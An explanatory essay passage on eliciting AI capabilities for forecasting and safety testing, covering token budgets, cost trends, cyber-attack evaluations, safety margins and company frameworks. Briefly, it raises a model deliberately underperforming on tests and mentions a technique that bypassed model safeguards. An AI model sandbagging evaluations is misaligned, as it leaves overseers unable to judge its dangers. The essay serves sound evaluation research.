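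Outsiders can rarely train the leading commercial models this way, and suitable data is scarce for jobs that take people days. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares cheaper ways to predict how well a base model will work as a coding agent after further training. Its best measure starts the model partway through a recorded coding session and gives it 32 tries at continuing. Across ten models, the ranking by this measure had a 0.93 correlation with the finished agents' ranking on command-line tasks. Ten models are too few to show that the measure would work for a new generation.

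### A curve instead of a single score

Testers can avoid choosing one budget by reporting the score at every budget up to some limit. McFadyen and colleagues do this by recording when each attempt first reaches its best score. If attempt i reaches score sᵢ after κᵢ tokens, the average score at budget t is

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where N is the number of attempts and 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if the attempt got there within t tokens and 0 otherwise. Suppose three attempts succeed after 1, 4 and 20 million tokens and a fourth fails. The score is 25% at 2.5 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million. One set of long runs therefore covers all the smaller budgets, although a model might work differently if it knew that it had few tokens.

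The slope at the end of the curve indicates whether the token limit was too low. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain from the last doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2 to convert it into points per tenfold increase. A model that goes from 60% to 63% in the last doubling is still gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase. They treat a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase as weak growth. By that standard, all six models had flattened out within 16,000 tokens on the medical questions in HealthBench, but all six were still improving at 10 million tokens on the command-line tasks in TerminalBench. A single small budget would have been adequate for HealthBench but misleading for TerminalBench.

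To measure trends, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models under the same protocol and at the same token budgets, across a wide range of budgets. This gives a crossing time for each budget, so a forecaster can see whether extra tokens change the measured speed or only the dates.

A curve still depends on the scaffold and on how the model spends its tokens. On HealthBench, ten short attempts together beat one long attempt once the total budget reached about 23,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, this happened at about 219,000 tokens, and on the other three benchmarks it happened only near the limit. A curve based on single long attempts can therefore be too low even when every model has plenty of tokens.

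### Tokens or money?

Token prices differ between models, so 50 million tokens cost more with some models than with others, and a limit of $50 buys different numbers of tokens. Token limits are easier to reproduce because they don't depend on prices. But they don't give models equal computation, because a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents per question with GPT-5.6 Luna.

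Much of the fall comes from newer models that reach the old score with cheaper tokens or fewer of them, so $50 doesn't buy 13 times as many tokens each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of using the same model fell by only about 10% a year. At constant quality, prices fell by about half, and the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu's quality-adjusted index tracks prices across the market, so their estimates can differ a great deal.

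The rate also depends on the task and on how long ago a model first reached the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye estimate a yearly rate of 75-fold when models first reach a score and 4.7-fold two years later. Suppose an AI can match an expert on a task for $10,000, and the expert charges $500. The cost has to fall 20-fold, which takes ln(20)/ln(R) years if it falls by a factor of R each year:

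| Yearly fall in cost | Time until the AI costs $500 |
|---|---|
| 75-fold (initial rate) | 8 months |
| 13-fold (average) | 14 months |
| 4.7-fold (rate after two years) | 23 months |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu's quality-adjusted token price) | 49 months |

For a recent result on tasks like those in Epoch AI's benchmarks, the answer is probably closer to 8 months than to 23, because the decline is fast at first. A forecast expressed in money therefore needs a separate estimate of price trends.

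If the budget is fixed, AI can pass a human marker solely because a company cuts its prices. That is reasonable for a forecast of use, since customers respond to prices, but it is weak evidence of research progress. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr points out that investors subsidise AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in prices may not reflect cheaper technology.

A budget can also grow with the task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, capped the AI's cost at various fractions of what a person would cost for the same task. Under such a rule, an eight-hour task gets 16 times the budget of a half-hour task. Time horizons doubled about every 3 months at each cap, although the AIs may have succeeded mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. A fixed token limit is the same for every task, so it restricts models more as they move on to longer work. This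 may be why the size of the limit had little effect on the speed in Redwood's tests but a large effect in AISI's.

### What combined scales inherit

A scale that combines many benchmarks can follow AI for longer than any single test, but it doesn't remove differences in elicitation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It models each score as

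score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent set-ups, and others come from outside sources that generally use different scaffolds for different models.

The formula has no term for elicitation, so a better scaffold looks like a more capable model. If a scaffold adds u to the log-odds of success, the apparent capability on that benchmark rises by u/α. For example, if u is 1.2, as it was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, and α is, say, 2, the apparent gain is 0.6 units. Frontier models have gained about 0.55 units a year, so this looks like 13 months of progress. If only one of four equally important scores benefits, the model's overall rating rises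 by about 3 months' worth of progress.

A general change in testing practice could therefore look like faster progress. In the same analysis, the estimated rate of progress roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Scores alone can't show how much of this increase came from models and how much from elicitation. The method also often gives false alarms of acceleration, averaging 38% on simulated data. A forecaster can reduce the effect of changes in testing practice by fitting the scale only to scores from consistent set-ups, but this leaves fewer models and benchmarks to use.

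Stable rankings don't guarantee a reliable estimate of speed. When Zhu removed benchmarks that might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But the yearly change in the price index moved by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, which is large compared with the main estimate of 0.73. Price trends and crossing times depend on how far apart the models are, not just on their order.

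### Matching the basis to the purpose

A fixed protocol with a generous budget is the best starting point for measuring research progress. For questions about pretraining, equal preparation should come first where possible. Even then, the scores will include elicitation that developers have built into training, so they can be used to measure how fast released models improve but not to explain why.

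A forecast of economic use needs cost data. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models with human experts by the money needed for each correct answer. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 20% of the time, a correct answer costs $10 on average, provided that checking answers is free. In most jobs checking costs money too, and its price may not fall as fast as the model's. The relevant score is the one an ordinary firm could get with elicitation it can buy or build, which may be well below the best score on a leaderboard.

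For warning time, the most useful basis is the best elicitation that a well-funded group could afford, because weaker elicitation may detect the strong crossing too late. The warning period begins when people learn that AI has passed the weak marker, and it ends when a model that can pass the strong one exists. Suppose a model released in January passes the weak marker but the result appears only in July, and a model released the following January passes the strong marker. By release dates the crossing took 12 months, but people had only 6 months of warning. A forecast of warning time should therefore date the weak marker by when the result appears and the strong marker by model release, as long as nobody presents the resulting interval as the speed at which models improved.

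### Wording a forecast question

A question for forecasters has to settle these choices in advance. Here is an example about the speed of progress in released models:

> On a set of 200 unpublished bookkeeping tasks, how many months will there be between the release of the first AI model to pass the weak human marker and the release of the first to pass the strong one? The weak marker is the median score of 40 people who have just finished a bookkeeping course, and the strong marker is the median score of 40 accountants with at least ten years' experience. Each person has a spreadsheet and up to two hours per task, may not use AI, and earns a bonus for accuracy. Every model runs in the organisers' published scaffold, with the same prompts, a spreadsheet and a code interpreter. The organisers do not fine-tune models. A model gets one attempt per task, with up to 50 million tokens, and submits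 one answer without receiving feedback. To pass a marker, a model must beat it on both halves of the task set, which the organisers split in advance. The crossing date is the public release date of the checkpoint they tested. Only results published by 31 December 2029 count. If one model is the first to pass both markers, the answer is zero. If no model has passed both by the deadline, the organisers cancel the question.

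Small changes would turn this into a different question. If the organisers accepted any scaffold, the question would measure best-available elicitation, and they would have to retest winning scaffolds on fresh tasks. Someone could also improve an old model's results with a new scaffold shortly before the deadline and make the crossing date a year or more earlier. If the limit were $100 instead of 50 million tokens, the organisers would have to state which day's prices apply. If they used prices from the day of release, later price cuts couldn't help an old model pass.

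Forecasters should also give more weight to short crossings than they would without a deadline, because the cancellation rule removes slow ones. To avoid this, the organisers could ask for the probability that the crossing takes less than 12 months, counting from the date a model passes the weak marker.

Forecasters also need past results from the same test. The organisers could provide them by running older models through the scaffold before the question opens. Otherwise, forecasters would have to rely on trends from other benchmarks, where the scaffolds and budgets may have changed between models.

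## What does this mean for tests of dangerous capabilities?

Some human markers matter because an AI that passes them could cause serious harm or help people cause it. Developers call these levels *capability thresholds* and publish frameworks that describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control when, among other things, it works about as well as an expert on complex, sustained tasks. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects. The time AI takes to get from one tier to the next is a crossing time, and OpenAI has that long to prepare stronger safeguards.

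Elicitation that is too weak will make a forecaster's predicted date too late, and it may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

### What a failed test shows

A model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities is a lower bound on what it can do. Completing a task in a sound test shows that the model can do it, but failing shows only that one way of eliciting the ability didn't work. Safety decisions nevertheless rest on the model's failures, because a developer who wants to release it without extra safeguards has to argue that it can't do the dangerous task.

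A pass is also limited evidence, because most tests are stand-ins for the real danger. Testers use simulated networks and written questions instead of real power grids and pathogens. OpenAI therefore doesn't treat a high score on its automated tests as proof that a model has reached a threshold, and considers evidence from experts and outside evaluators as well.

How much a failure should reassure a developer depends on how likely the test was to find the ability. Suppose the developer starts with a probability q that attackers could get a certain dangerous ability out of the model. If they could, the test reveals the ability with probability d, and if they couldn't, the model always fails. After a failure, the probability that attackers could get the ability out is

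q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose the probability q that a model has a dangerous ability is 30% before testing. If the test would find the ability 60% of the time when it is present, a model that fails the test still has about a 15% chance of having it. If the test would find it 90% of the time, the chance is only about 4%.

These probabilities also go out of date after the developer makes its decision, because users keep finding better prompts and scaffolds for as long as they have the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it again and restrict access, but once it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies people have kept.

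### Cyber tests with larger budgets

Cybersecurity provides clear evidence that ordinary test settings can miss dangerous abilities. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with the AI security company Irregular, in which recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when given more than 10 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as too hard.

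Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the model would reach 20% at about 14 million tokens. If the threshold were 20%, whether the model crossed it would depend only on its token budget.

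Many attackers could afford such budgets. An attempt under AISI's 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing costs more because it takes many tasks and several attempts at each. A suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost about $10,000 at that average, while an attacker with one target pays only for attempts on that target.

Longer simulated attacks show a similar effect. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

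Models also improved at a fixed token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack, and Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. But a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for the whole attack, so the step count overstates how close the model came to finishing.

AISI now estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. It reports that no model it tested finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, AISI would have recorded only failures, even for models that can carry out the whole attack.

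These results don't show exactly how much to adjust scores from tests with smaller budgets. AISI ran enough attempts to show that larger budgets help, but too few to measure success rates precisely, and it couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. It also notes that the effect may not hold for all software tasks. To distinguish a weak model from a test that allowed too little compute, AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as it gets more compute.

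### Which failures should count?

A larger budget doesn't help a model that refuses the task or misunderstands its tools. METR's elicitation guidelines address such failures. They are meant to let testers estimate what people could get out of a model with moderate further effort, without doing all that work in advance.

As in METR's own time-horizon tests, the tester first improves the elicitation on a development set and then runs the test set. METR sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them:

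- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. The tester fixes the problem and repeats the run, or simply counts the run as a success.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. The tester tries to reduce them on the development set, but lets those on the test set stand.
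- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, while one that checks less makes more mistakes. The tester can treat these as spurious, or work on them in the development set and let the rest stand.

Suppose a model completes 12 of 40 test tasks. The tester reads the records and finds that 6 of the 28 failures are spurious, 5 are tradeoffs and 17 are real. The raw score is 30%. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to 45%, and counting the tradeoffs too raises it to 57.5%.

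Developers have an incentive to call failures real limits of the model, since that keeps the score low. METR therefore wants testers to explain every failure in writing, so that an outsider can compare the explanation with the record of the run. Testers must not lower the score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. If a model often fails on easy tasks, they should also suspect that poor elicitation is the cause.

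At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team later tries to improve it. METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability the testers should be able to find. Doing this with many such models would give an estimate of d, but the estimate would probably be too high because planted abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones.

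METR based the guidelines on its experience with evaluations, but had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it wrote them. It calls its recommendations informed guesses, and it had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups.

### How large should a safety margin be?

METR also asks testers to leave a *safety margin* between the measured score and the dangerous level, to allow for capabilities that further elicitation might bring out after the test. The size of the margin should depend on how much elicitation is likely to improve before the developer can test again and act on the result.

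On a logarithmic scale, such as doublings of the time horizon, a developer could use

margin = s + rT + z√(σ² + (ρT)²)

Here s is the amount by which attackers' elicitation already beats the tester's, r is the expected gain per month from new methods, and T is the number of months until the developer has tested again and acted. σ is the standard error of the measurement, and ρ is the standard error of r. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, setting z to 1.64 makes the margin large enough in 95% of cases.

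Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 16 hours and that the developer needs one month to act on a result. Let s = 0.5 doublings, r = 0.1 doublings a month, σ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.05.

| Plan | T (months) | Margin (doublings) | Highest acceptable measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 3 months | 4 | 1.6 | 5.2 hours |
| Test every 6 months | 7 | 2.1 | 3.8 hours |
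| Publish the weights, allow for 3 years | 36 | 7.1 | 7 minutes |

A model with a measured horizon of 4 hours would be acceptable if it were tested every three months, but not every six months. More frequent testing therefore lets a developer release a more capable model at the same level of risk.

The last row is probably too strict, since people lose interest in old models and gains slow down. Newer models may also make the same ability widely available. But a developer who publishes weights can't correct the estimate later, so the margin has to cover a much longer period.

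The expected gain, r, is the hardest value to estimate. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to find a trend in the enhancements from Davidson and colleagues' survey. They say their growth estimates are very rough and involve a lot of guesswork, and they conclude that there isn't enough data. They want experiments that measure how well enhancements combine and how much they improve performance on tests relevant to dangerous capabilities, rather than on average across many tasks.

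Anthropic's earlier method included fixed numbers. It used 1% of compute for elicitation and kept a sixfold buffer below a threshold, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If we read the buffer as a factor of effective compute, it equals about 6 to 8 months of progress at the moderate growth rates used earlier. But many single enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey had gains of more than twentyfold, so one well-chosen tool could have used up the whole buffer.

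Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, after finding that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. In a review of the policy's first year, it also acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers. It judged the risk of serious under-elicitation to be low, but omissions like these would belong in s, and no estimate of future progress would reveal them.

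### Whose abilities does the test have to match?

A margin is meaningful only for particular people using a model under particular conditions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two aims. *Human-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on the harm people could cause by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on the harm the model might do if something it encounters in real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not.

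#### Limits on what people can do

To set the first limit, a developer uses a *red team*, a group that acts as attackers. The limit is sound if the red team is more capable than the people it represents, so assessing it means comparing the two groups' labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. If outsiders publish a better scaffold, the contractors can use it too, so the comparison holds as long as they repeat their tests.

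This reasoning fails for published weights, because no red team can match everything the research community might discover over several years. It works better for a model on secure servers, where the developer can treat conditions as fixed between tests. The developer tests against the methods available at the start of each period, adds a margin for that period, and tests again when conditions change.

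Developers can check whether a red team is as good as outsiders. Anthropic did this for its safeguards, a related but different problem from measuring a model's capabilities. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* compares an automated system with participants in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people to find ways around its safeguards. The comparison used bounties on biological-weapons filters from April to September 2026, and Anthropic concluded that it had met its goal of matching or beating the participants' combined findings. This is better evidence than assuming the internal team is good enough, but the company judged the result itself, and a government's attackers may be more skilled than bounty hunters.

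#### Limits on what the model might do

To set the second limit, the developer needs a version of the model that shows the worst the model might do in use. One approach is to train the model to help with any request and then prompt it to do the dangerous task. This works if the causes of poor test performance also appear during the helpfulness training, where the developer can correct them. A general reluctance to do harm would probably appear, as long as the training includes some dangerous tasks.

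Other causes may be harder to remove. A model that has learned to imitate people may do what a person would do when asked to fool a detector, instead of working out what would succeed. A model might also underperform deliberately, and its failures would then be poor evidence of what it can do.

The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous capability itself. This works only if the training tasks expose the same weaknesses as the test tasks. If a developer has only ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing, training may never correct a weakness that affects just one of the test tasks.

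The training also has to reward the model's best work. This becomes difficult near the top of the human range, where people may be unable to demonstrate or recognise the best solution. Even below that level, copying people can make a model worse. Redwood Research points out that AI agents in RE-Bench checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts. Training an agent to work like the experts could therefore remove a habit that helps it.

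### What frameworks and laws require

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies. OpenAI scored 90% for justifying that its elicitation methods were comprehensive and matched what attackers could do, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it would test, and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, but seven companies scored 10% or less.

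Many companies scored poorly on accounting for later elicitation. No company scored above 50% for describing how fine-tuning, scaffolds and other enhancements affect its assessments, and again seven scored 10% or less. Only Google DeepMind, at 50%, and Meta, at 25%, scored above 10% for monitoring changes outside the model, such as cheaper elicitation. These scores are for written commitments, so a company could test more or less carefully than its score suggests.

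Anthropic has since replaced the policy on which it was scored. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment, even of an old model, once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The company used calendar time because it had no better measure of the methods' effect. It had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible enhancements. Otherwise, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold.

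Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, requires a public risk report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models. The report must describe the evaluations and explain the company's reasoning. The policy's main text no longer sets an elicitation procedure, so readers have to judge from each report how hard the testers tried to draw out the models' capabilities.

OpenAI's framework addresses elicitation more directly. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. It adds safety margins but gives no general formula for their size. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

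| | Elicitation after the test | Timing of assessments | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Allows for widely accessible enhancements | Full assessment after six months of new methods, or sooner if the model improves enough | Acts as though the model has passed the threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No set procedure | Risk report every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | Explains its judgement in the report |
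| OpenAI | Treats results as a lower bound and adds a margin | May assess at any stage, including after release | Has treated models as past the threshold |

OpenAI applied this approach to its model Astra in August 2026. Preliminary results were strong enough that OpenAI couldn't rule out the critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Before reaching a final finding, OpenAI tightened security and paused work that didn't meet the new requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

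eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. These reviews give testers several chances to correct an early underestimate of a model's capabilities.

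When evaluators treat doubtful cases as crossings, the result depends more on how they judge which cases are doubtful. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

#### The law

Governments have based some rules on these company frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers the internal use of models. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

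OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both sets of rules, so regulators can compare its conduct with what it wrote about lower bounds and margins. Under California's rule, though, a company that promises little about elicitation has little to violate. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also draws on company frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

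The EU can also check a developer's results itself. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) explains that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them and, if necessary, restrict their availability. An official test would still need good elicitation, since a regulator's failure to elicit a capability is no stronger evidence of its absence than a developer's.

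### Can elicitation be too strong?

Testers can also overstate the danger by assuming an attacker with unlimited money, expert scaffolds and immediate feedback. Many real attackers have none of these. A margin based on the most capable attacker could keep a useful model from doctors, programmers and security teams for months, even though few people could have misused it the way the testers did.

Feedback varies between fields, which is a good reason to use different margins for them. Hackers usually get feedback immediately, but a novice who follows a model's laboratory advice may not find out what went wrong. AISI expects larger budgets to help less where feedback is poor, so a margin based on cyber tests would probably be too large for many biological tasks.

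Poor scoring can also exaggerate the risk. In one experiment by Riegler and colleagues, an automated judge counted 40% of the attempts to get harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a person who checked those answers found no usable harmful content in any of them. The judge had often counted well-organised refusals as successes. Only one person checked the answers, but other automated graders also found far less harm than the first judge.

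In another experiment, a small model running inside a specially built scaffold found all nine weaknesses planted in a program. Without the scaffold's hand-made parts, it found none that the researchers could confirm by running the program. Most of the ability came from the scaffold, so withholding the model would have done little to reduce the danger.

Restrictions have already interrupted access to useful models. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. As Riegler and colleagues recount, Anthropic understood the government to be responding to a technique that bypassed the models' safeguards and exposed software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in saying so, but there was no agreed way to measure how much the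 technique added to what people could already do. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after its researchers tested the safeguards.

These are good arguments against unlimited budgets, but they don't justify the small budgets in many tests. An attacker needs no special skill to raise a token limit and can download a published scaffold. Prices also fall quickly. If they keep falling at Epoch AI's average rate, 13-fold a year, an attack that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year.

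Testers can choose a realistic budget by calculating an attack's *cost per success*, Irregular's counterpart to the cost per correct answer in economic forecasts. AISI found that on difficult tasks this cost first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is an estimate of what the attack would cost a sensible attacker. Almost anyone could afford $300, but most criminals could not afford $3 million, though a government could.

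Better testing can also help developers avoid unnecessary restrictions. Suppose a harmful release would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary restriction. The developer should then restrict the model if the probability that it has a dangerous ability is above 10%. In the earlier example, that probability was about 15% after the model failed the weaker test, so the developer should restrict it. After a failure on the stronger test, the probability was about 4%, so the developer could release the model.

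### Evidence for setting the margin

The most useful evidence would be a record of how far later teams exceed the original test results. A developer could keep every checkpoint it has assessed and retest it after 6, 12 and 24 months with the best methods then available. The average improvement would give r, and the variation between models would give ρ. The tests should cover the dangerous capabilities themselves and try new methods both individually and in combination.

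Estimating s requires evidence about attackers. People who investigate real misuse could record which models, scaffolds and budgets the attackers used and how much they knew beforehand. Red teams could then work under the same limits, with and without feedback. This would show which fields need a larger margin, although the most skilled attackers are the least likely to appear in the records.

Confirming that a margin is large enough would take a long time, even without any failures. If later elicitation stayed within the margin for each of 20 models, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the same 3/K rule that applies to repeated attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take about 60 models without a failure, and related models give less information than independent ones. A single failure, by contrast, could reveal a serious gap in the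 method, and the developer could enlarge the margin before its next release.
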